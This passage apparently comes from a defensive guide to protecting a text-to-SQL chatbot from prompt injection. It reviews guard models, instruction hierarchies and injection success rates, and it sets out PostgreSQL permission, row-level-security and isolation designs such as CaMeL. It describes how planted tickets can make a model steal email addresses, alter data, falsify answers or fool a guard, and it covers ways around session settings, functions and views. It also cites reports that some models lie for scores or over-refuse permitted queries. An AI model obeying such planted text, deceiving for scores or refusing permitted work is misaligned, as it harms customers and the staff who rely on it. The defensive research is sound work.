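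In their tests, the guard stopped both indirect attacks (answer manipulation and multi-step query injection). An early version added 0.35 to 0.51 seconds per question, increasing response time by about 8% to 20%.

The researchers later compared three versions of the guard on 60 planted texts their security analysts had written. GPT-3.5 detected 55% of the texts when it received only the rows and 88% when it also received the user's question. The question probably helps because a request to change an email address looks out of place when someone has asked about job postings. GPT-3.5 detected 100% when it also had to write out its reasoning about the rows before deciding. GPT-4 detected between 93% and 98% in all three versions.

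Rebuff, an open-source detector for prompt injection in general, caught 78% with GPT-3.5 and 80% with GPT-4. Pedro and colleagues suggest that these rates are lower because Rebuff's prompt doesn't mention SQL and because its comparison with a store of known attacks works less well when a query result mixes the planted text with other rows.

On a larger set of 1,120 texts, which included variations generated by an LLM, the best version of the guard missed about five. It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, but GPT-4 had generated those results, so they may have been tidier than real customers' writing. The sample is also small. A guard that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless results would still have a 22% chance of raising no false alarms on 150 of them (0.99¹⁵⁰).

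A false alarm from this guard is more disruptive than one at the form because the program rejects the whole result. If the guard wrongly flags 1% of tickets and each result contains ten, about 10% of questions get no answer. The program could instead check each ticket separately and leave out only the flagged ones. The employee would then get a summary, but it might omit a genuine complaint, so the program should also show how many tickets it left out.

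To save time, Pedro and colleagues put a small classifier in front of the LLM guard, which then checks the rows only if the classifier finds no attack. This reduced total checking time by 56% on the 60 planted texts. But in the shop, nearly every result is harmless and would go through both checks, so the classifier would usually add time.

These results come from models now several generations old, and a newer screening product, Azure's Prompt Shield, missed nearly all the texts that Shah planted in cloud logs. The two sets of attacks are too different to compare directly, but they show that one detection rate is a poor predictor of how well another detector will do, or how well the same detector will do on another kind of text. A guard that looks for instructions may also miss false facts, as the filters that Karunanidhi and Rai tested did.

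The guard is also an LLM, so an attacker can target it with prompt injection too. A ticket might include a false note to the guard saying that the shop has already approved the ticket's contents. The guard can only accept or reject rows, so an attacker who deceives it gains no access to the database and still has to deceive the main model. But if both run on the same LLM, the same wording may work on both.

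Pedro and colleagues' analysts wrote their texts to attack chatbots, so the 100% detection rate doesn't show how well the guard would withstand someone trying to evade it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero.

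### Training models to rank instructions

Developers train models to weigh instructions by their source. The system prompt ranks highest, then the user's message, then text returned by a tool. In a typical training example, a user asks for a summary of a document that contains an instruction to do something else. The training rewards the model for summarising the document without following that instruction.

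This ranking is called an *instruction hierarchy*. Ahmed and colleagues cite Wallace and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning models on such examples made them more resistant to conflicting instructions from less trusted sources. Ahmed and colleagues also describe StruQ, which uses delimiters and special tokens to show the model where each part of the prompt came from. They caution that a model may not follow these signals unless its developer has fine-tuned it on the same scheme. A model may therefore ignore tags that the shop invents for its own prompt.

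The shop usually can't retrain a commercial model, but its code affects how much the training helps. If the program joins the instructions, question and rows into one piece of text, as in LangChain's older tutorial, the text no longer shows where each part came from. Returning the rows in a separate message labelled as tool output preserves the distinction the model was trained to make.

OpenAI now automates the search for attacks to train against. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained through self-play to find weaknesses before wider release. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models already scored too close to the maximum on commonly used robustness tests for those tests to reveal further progress.

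Even a model that ranked instructions perfectly could still believe a planted fact, such as the false comment about tax.

### Current resistance rates

Developers publish some of their test results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. In OpenAI's tests, planted instructions (indirect attacks) still succeeded much more often than instructions typed by a user (direct attacks). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures from an August 2026 update to the system card. About 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.32% of the time on the Terra variant and 2.94% on Luna.

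In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. If the 97.13% figure is a rate per attempt, about one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded.

The security company Gray Swan runs a separate test that allows up to 15 attacks and counts the model as compromised if any succeeds. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. The December results come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and, for Kimi, Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

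| Model | Results published | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | not given | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | not given | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | July 2026 | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | not given | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | not given | 2.3% |
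| Gemini 4 Carbon | December 2026 | not given | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | December 2026 | not given | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | December 2026 | not given | 94.3% |

The July and December figures may not be comparable, because Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now refers to version 2.0 of the benchmark. Differences within each group are still large enough to matter when the shop chooses a model. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, and says it pays for its public evaluations itself. It has developed other benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model had the worst result here.

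Models can rank differently on different tests. Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models on Gray Swan's benchmark but the least robust in OpenAI's own tests. A low attack success rate also doesn't rule out a successful attack. PromptArmor, a security vendor, claims successes against frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark.

Earlier contests with human attackers support the same warning. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, trying to hijack an agent without the user noticing. No model resisted every attack. The paper on the contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and British and American government institutes.

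An attack's success depends as much on the agent's environment as on the model. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

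None of these tests used a SQL chatbot that reads customers' tickets, so the shop needs to plant its own test tickets in a copy of the database. A simple test would be to ask the chatbot the usual questions with and without the planted tickets, then compare its answers and SQL queries.

### When attempts are free

The shop's form is free to use, so an attacker can keep trying after failures. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

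More attempts helped the attacker a great deal, but less than they would have if each had an independent 4.7% chance of success. In that case, the success rate would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The lower measured rates suggest that some situations are much harder to attack than others and that repeated attempts often fail for the same reason.

An attacker can also try many companies once each. If 1,000 companies run similar chatbots and each chatbot reads one planted ticket, two attacks succeed on average at Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt. This average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, although one wording might fail everywhere or work at many companies at once. Each company receives only one suspicious ticket, so none can recognise the campaign from its own records.

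The 0.2% comes from attacks prepared for a benchmark. The rate might be lower for an ordinary attacker and higher for one who tests tickets on a copy of the chatbot.

### Costs and benefits

These measures are worth using even though each can fail, because they take little work to add. A length limit takes one line of code, and marking stored text takes a few sentences in the prompt. Switching to a better-trained model may only require changing a setting.

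Combining filters can also work well. Ahmed and colleagues tested a system that screened users' messages, ranked retrieved text below the developer's instructions and checked the model's answers. It cut the success rate of attacks across GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B from 71.4% to 11.3%. The system added a median delay of 61.2 milliseconds and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless samples. At that rate, if the shop's employees asked 20 harmless questions a day, they would see about one false alarm a day.

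Safeguards around newer models have had similar effects. Anthropic reports that an early set of safeguards for its browser extension lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, but an improved set lowered it to 1.4%. The attacker in Anthropic's tests could adapt and had 100 attempts in each environment. VentureBeat reports that safeguards for Opus 4.8 in a coding environment cut the success rate of single attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%.

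Repeated attempts reduce this benefit. In the test of Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, the chance that at least one of 200 attack attempts would succeed was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

A filter reduces the number of successful attacks only if it catches texts that the model would otherwise obey. Suppose each of the 1,000 companies adds a filter that catches 95% of planted tickets. If the filter is equally likely to catch tickets that would work and tickets that would fail, the average number of successes falls from two to 0.1. If it catches only tickets that the model would have ignored, the average remains two. In either case, the database's permissions and the limits on outgoing data have to contain an average of at most two successful attacks per 1,000 planted tickets. At the 71.4% success rate for Ahmed and colleagues' unprotected models, they would have to contain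 about 700.

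## Limiting what the chatbot's queries can read and change

Even if the model follows instructions planted in a ticket, the database runs the resulting SQL only if the chatbot's login has the permissions the query needs.

### One login for everybody

The shop's chatbot sends every query through one service account, so the database receives the same login name whether the owner or a trainee asks the question. Suppose the help desk software hides customers' email addresses from trainees. A trainee asks the chatbot about open tickets, and a ticket planted by an attacker makes the model request every address in the `customers` table. The database runs the query because the service account may read that table, even though neither the trainee nor the attacker is allowed to see the addresses.

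This is a database version of the confused deputy problem. The service account needs enough rights to answer everyone who uses the chatbot, so anyone who can influence one query can use rights meant for other users. The database also logs every query under the chatbot's login, so the shop can't tell whose question led to a theft unless the chatbot's program keeps its own record.

### Roles described only in the prompt

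The easiest response is to leave the service account as it is and tell the model who is asking. Pedro and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 by putting the user's ID in the prompt, along with a rule that queries should return only that user's data. The rule blocked some attacks, but a user who claimed to be user 2 received user 2's email address in every run on both the SQL chain and the SQL agent.

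Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested newer models with honest questions. In role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to roles such as sales analyst and assigns people to those roles. The researchers started from Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, three text-to-SQL benchmarks with 53 databases. LiveSQLBench also includes requests to change data. For each database, an LLM proposed plausible job roles and listed the tables, columns and operations each role could use. Four reviewers with database expertise checked every set of roles, and at least three had to approve it. A program added some administrator roles with partly random permissions. Pairing 3,160 questions with the roles produced 21,502 test items.

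Each question comes with a reference query *Y\** written by experts. A program extracts the permissions that this query needs, Perm(*Y\**), and compares them with the role's permissions, Π_r. The model should answer if

Perm(*Y\**) ⊆ Π_r

and refuse otherwise. In the shop, a packer who may read only the `orders` table could ask for the total of order 12, but not for the name of the customer who placed it. The model receives the question, the schema and the role's permissions, and returns either a query or a refusal. Fei and colleagues paired each question with one random role per run and averaged five runs.

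The table shows the share of items on which a model broke the rules, either by using something forbidden or by answering a question it should have refused.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Snowflake-Arctic-R1-7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |
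| *Items that call for a refusal* | *47%* | *65%* | *76%* |

Snowflake's small model, trained specifically for text-to-SQL, almost never refused. The other models did much better, but the percentages understate how often they broke the rules because the totals include questions that the role was allowed to ask. If all the violations on LiveSQLBench were on items that called for a refusal, Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules on about 17% of those items (13.3/76) and GPT-5 on about 23%. Sonnet 4.5 also wrongly refused 8.6% of all items, which is more than a third of the requests it should have answered.

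Only some violations expose data. On BIRD, GPT-5-mini broke the rules on about 194 of 1,534 questions per run. In about 69 of these cases, or 4.5% of all questions, its query named a forbidden column. In nearly all the other cases, the query used only permitted columns to answer a question that required different ones, so the user would have received a wrong answer but no forbidden data.

Leaving the forbidden tables and columns out of the prompt raised GPT-5-mini's violation rate from 12.7% to 26.8%. The model named forbidden columns about twice as often, apparently by guessing. Four weaker models improved but still broke the rules on 29% to 55% of items. Fine-tuning the text-to-SQL model Llama-3-SQLCoder on examples with roles cut its violation rate on Spider from about 50% to 5.6%, but it then wrongly refused 20% of all items.

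Fei and colleagues also ran a small test of row-level rules, such as one that allows access to only a single region's rows. GPT-5 broke these rules on 2.2% of items and Sonnet 4.5 on 2.8%, and each wrongly refused 9% to 10% of items.

Newer models may respect roles more reliably than these, but the benchmark contains no planted records, so it measures only how often models break the rules by accident. Fei and colleagues conclude that the database or another deterministic check must enforce the permissions. Describing the role in the prompt is still useful, because a database can only reject a forbidden query, while a model given the role can explain the refusal or answer from permitted columns.

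### A narrower role

In PostgreSQL, a login is itself a role, and a new role can't read the shop's tables until someone grants it access. The shop can create one for the chatbot:

```sql
CREATE ROLE chatbot LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON tickets, orders TO chatbot;
GRANT SELECT (id, name) ON customers TO chatbot;
```

The chatbot can now read tickets, orders and customers' names. The database returns a permission error if a planted ticket makes the model write an UPDATE statement, or if any query requests `customers.email`. The role also prevents the chatbot from writing stolen data back to a ticket. The website keeps its own login, so customers can still submit tickets.

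PostgreSQL permissions are cumulative. If the chatbot's role can already read the whole `customers` table, granting it access to two columns doesn't remove its access to the others. The shop therefore needs to test the role by querying a column it shouldn't be able to read.

Restricting a column with grants also doesn't protect the same information when it is available through other columns. Customers often type their email address or phone number into a ticket, and the chatbot can read `tickets.body`. Someone may also be able to calculate a forbidden value from permitted ones, such as a salary from an hourly wage and the hours worked. Fei and colleagues give this example, and their benchmark doesn't count such inferences as violations.

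The shop can narrow access further with a *view*, a stored query that users can read like a table:

```sql
CREATE VIEW open_complaints AS
  SELECT id, body FROM tickets WHERE status = 'open';
GRANT SELECT ON open_complaints TO chatbot;
```

If the chatbot can access this view but not the `tickets` table, it can't read closed tickets or see which customer wrote which complaint. It doesn't need permission to read the table itself because a PostgreSQL view normally reads its table with the permissions of the view's owner. Pedro and colleagues also recommend moving sensitive information into separate tables or databases that the LLM can't access.

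Functions can defeat a read-only role. A developer might write a function called `close_ticket` for the help desk and mark it `SECURITY DEFINER`, which makes it run with its owner's permissions. PostgreSQL lets every role call a new function by default, so the chatbot could close a ticket with a statement that looks like an ordinary read:

```sql
SELECT close_ticket(41);
```

Such functions can also return data that the calling role can't read directly, as PostgreSQL's documentation notes. Some database extensions add functions that contact other servers, which would give stolen data another way out. The shop can withdraw the default permission and then grant each login only the functions it needs:

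```sql
REVOKE EXECUTE ON ALL FUNCTIONS IN SCHEMA public FROM PUBLIC;
```

This covers only functions that already exist in that schema, so the shop must also change the default for new ones.

Some tools leave the login's permissions unchanged and run each query in a read-only transaction, in which the database rejects changes. This is weaker than a read-only role because, if the tool accepts several statements at once, the generated SQL can end the transaction and make changes in a new one.

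### Rules for each row

Suppose the shop also lets customers use the chatbot to ask about their own orders and tickets. Table and column grants can't separate one customer's rows from another's, but row-level security can. The shop turns it on for each table and writes a policy:

```sql
ALTER TABLE tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_tickets ON tickets
  FOR SELECT TO chatbot
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);
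```

The `orders` and `customers` tables need similar policies. When customer 7 logs in and asks a question, the program stores that number in a session setting before it runs the model's query:

```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL app.customer_id = '7';
SELECT id, body FROM tickets;
COMMIT;
```

PostgreSQL adds the policy's condition to the query, so the result contains only customer 7's tickets even though the model's query selected all of them. Telemetry's *Postgres row level security in practice* describes this use of a session setting with a policy as a common pattern for applications that keep several customers' data in the same tables.

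Certain logins skip the policies altogether. PostgreSQL's documentation lists superusers, roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute and, normally, the table's owner. The first two always bypass row-level security, as the login in the Supabase demonstration did. Owners are easy to overlook, because a small application often uses the login that created its tables for everything. The shop can make the owner subject to the policies with one command:

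```sql
ALTER TABLE tickets FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
```

A view can let the chatbot bypass row policies, because PostgreSQL normally applies the policies of the view's owner rather than those of the role querying the view. If the same unrestricted login owns both the table and the view, the chatbot can read every customer's tickets through the view. Creating the view with the `security_invoker` option makes the database apply the chatbot's own policies, but the chatbot then also needs permission to read the underlying table.

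The session setting is another weak point because the policy compares each row with `app.customer_id`, and PostgreSQL lets any role change a custom setting like this. If planted text makes the model write SQL that changes the number to 8 before reading the tickets, the query will return customer 8's tickets. Accepting only SELECT statements doesn't fully prevent this, because PostgreSQL has a built-in function that can change settings from within a SELECT. The chatbot's role would also have to lose permission to call that function.

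A safer design gives each user a separate database login and uses the login name in the policy. This is practical for a dozen employees but awkward for thousands of customers. Connecting through a shared login and then switching to the user's role doesn't give the same protection, because generated SQL can switch the role back.

Row-level security can also mislead an honest user, because the database leaves out rows without reporting an error. If a policy limits an employee to northern customers, a question about total sales returns the northern total, and the model may present it as the total for the whole shop. The program should therefore state in each answer which rows the user is allowed to see.

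### Binding a query to its user

Google Cloud offers a feature that keeps the user's identity out of the generated SQL. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* describes views with a named gap for a value such as the user's ID, and recommends them for queries translated from natural language. For the shop, such a view would be:

```sql
CREATE VIEW my_tickets WITH (security_barrier) AS
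  SELECT id, body FROM tickets
  WHERE customer_id = $@app_end_userid;
```

The program sends the database the model's query and the customer's ID separately, and the ID applies the whole time the query runs. This reverses the roles in a parameterised query, since the model can write any SQL but the program supplies the value that determines whose rows it gets. The `security_barrier` option makes the database apply the view's condition first, so that a function in the model's query can't inspect rows the view excludes.

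A view that filters rows by customer ID protects other customers' data only if the model can't choose the ID. If the model supplies the ID as a tool argument, a planted record can cause it to supply another customer's. Google's *alloydb-ai-nl Tool* documentation, which covers an MCP tool for querying AlloyDB databases, strongly recommends having the program take such parameters from the user's login or fix them in advance, because the LLM can't see them. The chatbot's database role must also have no access to the underlying table, or the model could query it directly.

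Google Cloud announced that these views were available in AlloyDB and coming soon to its Cloud SQL and Spanner databases. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views* now also documents them for Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL.

Oracle's Virtual Private Database instead attaches row and column policies directly to tables or views. These policies also apply to queries that an LLM writes through Select AI, Oracle's text-to-SQL feature. In September 2025, Supabase said it was planning an MCP server that would use a developer's existing permissions and row-level security policies.

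### Rewriting and checking queries

If the database has no suitable row policies, the program can add the restriction to each query itself. Pedro and colleagues built a parser that replaces each sensitive table in the model's query with a subquery containing only permitted rows. A configuration file lists the tables and the condition for each one. Suppose customer 7 is using the shop's chatbot and a planted record makes the model write this query:

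```sql
SELECT email FROM customers;
```

The parser changes it to:

```sql
SELECT email FROM (
  SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id = 7
) AS customers_alias;
```

The result contains only the email address of the customer who asked. The rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average, which a chatbot user wouldn't notice.

A rewriter protects only the table references it finds. References can appear in many places, such as nested queries and joins, and may include the schema name, as in `public.customers`. Even a perfect parser might miss a reference outside the query. If a view called `mailing_list` reads from `customers`, a query on the view doesn't mention the table, and a function can hide the table in the same way. A database policy is safer here because it belongs to the table, although the exceptions for owners and privileged roles still apply. If the shop uses a rewriter, it should also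 limit the chatbot's role to the listed tables, so that a query on `mailing_list` causes an error.

Pedro and colleagues also built a checker that accepts only SELECT statements, which added 0.7 milliseconds on average. *AgentNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-to-SQL agent from the bank JPMorganChase with a similar check. The check blocks nine kinds of statement, including those that insert, update or delete data and create or drop tables.

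The list of forbidden statements omits those that change session settings, and it wouldn't block a call to a function such as `close_ticket`, which changes data. Accepting only SELECT is stricter, but the checker has to parse the whole query, because PostgreSQL allows a statement that deletes rows in its first part and selects from the deleted rows in its second. Under a read-only role, the database would reject that statement even if the checker missed it.

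### Limits on time and size

None of these rules prevents a query from being too expensive, like the join on customers' tickets that 2,000 planted rows made about 100 times larger. A timeout limits the damage:

```sql
ALTER ROLE chatbot SET statement_timeout = '5s';
```

PostgreSQL now cancels any of the chatbot's statements that run for more than five seconds. Generated SQL could change this setting too, so the program should also keep its own timer and cancel the query from outside. The timeout protects other users of the database, but the employee who asked about repeated complaints still gets no answer, and preventing that answer may have been the attacker's only goal.

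A row limit slows data theft, and the SQL tool in *AgentNLQ* has a configurable one. Suppose the shop has 10,000 customers, and its program passes the model at most 100 rows per query and allows at most five queries per question. A hijacked agent that can read email addresses could collect up to 500 of them from one question.

A query can get around this limit by joining many values into one. It could return all 10,000 addresses in a single row of about 250,000 characters, at 25 characters each. The program also needs to limit the length of the result. LangChain's default cut-off of 300 characters per string would leave about 12 addresses in that row.

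The program has to apply both limits after the query runs, so they don't stop a query from copying data between tables inside the database, and only denying write permission prevents that.

### A customer and an employee

The protection these controls provide depends on who asks the question. In the first case, customer 7 asks, and row policies limit the chatbot to that customer's rows in all three tables. The chatbot can't see other customers' tickets, so an attacker can't reach customer 7 through the ticket form. The attacker has to use text that every customer is allowed to read, such as a product description in a supplier's feed.

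Suppose a planted description makes the model request every customer's email address. The database returns only the row with customer 7's own address. If 300 customers ask about that product and the model follows the instruction 5% of the time, the attacker can expect at most 15 addresses, even with a working way to get data out of the system. With an unrestricted service account, a single success would expose all 10,000 addresses.

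A hijacked query can still do harm with only one customer's permissions. If the shop lets customers change their email address through the chatbot, the query can replace customer 7's address with the attacker's, which is enough to take over the account. The row policy allows this because customer 7 is entitled to make the same change.

In the second case, the asking user is a support employee who may see every customer. The row policy for employees has a condition that is always true:

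```sql
CREATE POLICY staff_read ON customers
  FOR SELECT TO support_chatbot USING (true);
```

If the role can also read the `email` column, the hijacked query can return all 10,000 addresses without breaking any access rule. Running the query under the employee's own identity does not prevent this, as in the Atlassian demonstration.

The shop can limit this theft only by giving the chatbot fewer rights than the employee. A chatbot that summarises complaints doesn't need email addresses, so its database role can omit that column, and the employee can still look up addresses in the help desk software. The shop could also divide the customers among its staff. If each of 20 employees had 500 customers, one hijacked question would expose at most 500 customers, although an attacker could send a planted ticket to each employee.

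No matter how much the shop narrows the role, a chatbot that summarises complaints has to read them, so a planted ticket can still make it collect what other customers wrote in theirs. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes David C's advice that a system may not be a good use for an LLM if its security can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### The false answer

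Pedro and colleagues tested four defences against the attacks they had developed: query checking, query rewriting, the guard model and *preloading*. In preloading, the program puts the asking user's data in the prompt in advance so that the model has less need to query the database. The table shows which defences stopped each attack.

| Attack | Query checking | Query rewriting | Preloading | Guard model |
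|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks the chatbot to change or delete data | yes | no | no | no |
| User asks for other people's data | no | yes | yes | no |
| Planted record makes the agent change data | yes | no | no | yes |
| Planted record falsifies the answer | no | no | no | yes |

The researchers didn't test a planted record that makes the agent read other people's data. Query rewriting should restrict such a query too, because the parser handles the SQL the same way whether a user or a record prompted it.

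Only the guard model stopped the false answer, and it can make mistakes. The other defences restrict the chatbot's queries or reduce the need for them, but this attack on the shop needs only a permitted SELECT on `open_complaints`.

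## Keeping row text away from the model that writes queries

Database permissions limit what a hijacked query can do. The shop can also prevent the hijacking by keeping text from outside users away from the model that chooses the queries. If that model never reads a planted ticket, the ticket can't change which query it chooses.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, gives a more general rule. Once an agent has read untrusted input, its design must make it impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. The researchers think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so the designs they propose limit what an agent can do.

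### The protection a SQL chain already has

Within a single question, a strict SQL chain keeps row text from influencing the query, because its only query has already run when the rows reach the model. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a simple chain of this kind that answers questions about crime in Chicago.

This protection fails if chat history keeps the planted ticket in the prompt when the model writes the next query. Deleting the rows from the history but keeping the model's answer isn't enough, because the ticket may have influenced the answer.

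A safer history contains only the employee's questions and the earlier SQL, which the model wrote before it read any rows. That is enough for many follow-up questions. If the employee asks how much the customers with open tickets have spent, the model can reuse the condition from its first query:

```sql
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders
WHERE customer_id IN
  (SELECT customer_id FROM tickets WHERE status = 'open');
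```

Retries can also expose the model to row text. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a text-to-SQL program that by default shows the model up to three result rows while it evaluates a query. If the model then rewrites the query, it has already read text from outside users. Error messages carry a similar risk. When a query tries to convert a ticket body to a number, PostgreSQL quotes the body in the error. The fuller version of the Chicago program checks queries with PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command, which plans a query without running it, so errors from this check don't contain customers' text.

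The schema needs the same care, because any sample rows and imported column comments included with it reach the model before it writes a query. The organization running the tool has to leave them out or replace them with rows and comments it wrote itself.

### Fixing every query in advance

In the strictest design, which the paper calls the *action-selector pattern*, developers write the queries, and the model only picks one and fills in its placeholders. Summers and colleagues object that such patterns require developers to predict all the data that future tasks will need. This objection applies less to the *plan-then-execute pattern*, in which the model can write new queries for each question but must write them all before it reads any results.

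Suppose the employee asks what customers are complaining about and how much those customers have spent:

1. The model receives the question and the schema. It writes one query for the open tickets' text and the spending query shown above.
2. The program saves both queries and accepts no more.
3. The program runs them.
4. A model with no tools receives the results and writes the answer.

A planted ticket that asks for customers' email addresses reaches the model at the fourth step, when it can no longer run a query. The spending query still depends on which tickets are open, but the database links tickets to spending by customer ID, without the model reading the tickets.

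The plan has to contain the complete SQL. In the paper's example of an assistant that manages files, the plan allows only the search and move commands. Planted text can still make the model find sensitive files and put them on a public drive, because the plan doesn't specify which files the commands apply to. A plan that let the shop's chatbot run two queries without specifying their SQL would have the same weakness, since the model could write the second query after reading the tickets.

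### Sending rows straight to the screen

If the employee is willing to read the tickets, the program can run the model's query and display the rows as a table without sending them to any model. The employee can then ask follow-up questions without bringing ticket text into the model's prompt.

The design-patterns paper applies a similar idea to a more elaborate SQL agent, which also writes Python code to analyse results and draw charts. In its unprotected form, this agent keeps revising its queries and code until it judges the answer sufficient. The paper compares four designs:

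| Design | Effect on planted text | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No special protection | can cause data theft, changes or harmful code | none |
| Only generated code processes the rows | cannot influence any model | the agent can't judge whether the data answer the question |
| Python runs in isolation | harmful code does less damage, but data can still leak | no loss of usefulness |
| Users or filters check each step | some attacks fail | many approval requests, or false alarms and extra computing |

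The second design suits calculations better than prose, because code written in advance can chart the number of tickets per month but can't summarise what customers wrote in them. According to the paper, isolation is also less necessary for SQL than for Python, because SQL is more specialised and databases have their own access rules.

### A second model that fills in a form

Answering questions about the content of tickets requires a model that reads them. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed the *dual LLM pattern*, which uses two models. A privileged model with access to tools plans the work, while a quarantined model without tools reads outside text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's output by name without reading it. For example, it can tell the program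 to show the user a stored summary.

If the planner needs to read the result, the program can restrict it to a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. This is *typed extraction*. Suppose the employee asks for the most common complaint and how much the customers who made it have spent:

1. The planner writes a query for the open tickets and a question for the reading model, with "damaged", "late", "wrong item", "refund" and "other" as the only allowed answers.
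2. The program runs the query and sends each ticket to the reading model separately.
3. The program rejects any answer that isn't on the list and counts the rest.
4. The planner receives the counts, such as six damaged and four late, and writes a spending query with a placeholder for customer IDs.
5. The program fills in the IDs of the customers who reported damage and runs the query.

The planner can safely read the counts because they contain none of the customers' wording. It can then use what it learns about the tickets to choose its next query, which restores part of the loop that a fixed plan removes.

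Sending the tickets to the reading model separately also prevents a planted ticket from changing any label but its own. If the model received all ten together, one planted ticket could change every label. Sending them separately requires ten model calls instead of one. The design-patterns paper calls this arrangement the *LLM map-reduce pattern*.

The two-model design loses much of this protection if the quarantined model can reply in prose. In *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, the quarantined model writes a summary for the planner. Its instructions forbid it to reproduce anything that looks like a prompt or directive, but it may disobey them after reading a planted text. A program can check that "late" is on a list of five words, but it has no comparable way to check that a summary contains no instructions.

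The type should be as narrow as the question allows. *PlanGuard* (2026), which describes a defence with an isolated planner, notes that extra text in a date, ID or currency field often causes a format error. A number with unlimited digits leaves more room for a hidden message than one between 0 and 10,000.

### CaMeL: the plan as a program

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, makes the planner write its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter built for the purpose runs the program and calls the tools. A simplified program for the shop might be:

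```python
tickets = run_query(
    "SELECT id, body FROM tickets WHERE status = 'open'")
counts = {"damaged": 0, "late": 0, "other": 0}
for t in tickets:
    reason = ask_reader("What is the complaint?",
                        t.body, choices=list(counts))
    counts[reason] += 1
show_user(counts)
```

The planner writes all of this from the employee's question and the schema. The tickets exist only as values inside the running program, where the reading model can inspect them but the planner can't.

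CaMeL also addresses a flaw in the original two-model design. Willison reproduces an example from the CaMeL paper in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though its plan is still correct.

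To prevent this, the interpreter attaches a record to each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the record lists where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the call and these records, then allows or denies the call. An email to an unknown address might need the user's approval. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain these policies.

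*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's basic guarantee as *control-flow integrity*, which means that the agent can follow only a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside text may affect which of the plan's branches runs, but it cannot add a new one, even if planted text completely deceives the model that reads it.

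CaMeL was tested with GPT-5.2 against the attack from *OMNI-LEAK*, in which planted public data makes a SQL agent query a private database. The attack failed in all five trials, and the agents still answered every ordinary query correctly. Five trials alone would be weak evidence, but the design also explains the result, because the planner never reads the planted instructions.

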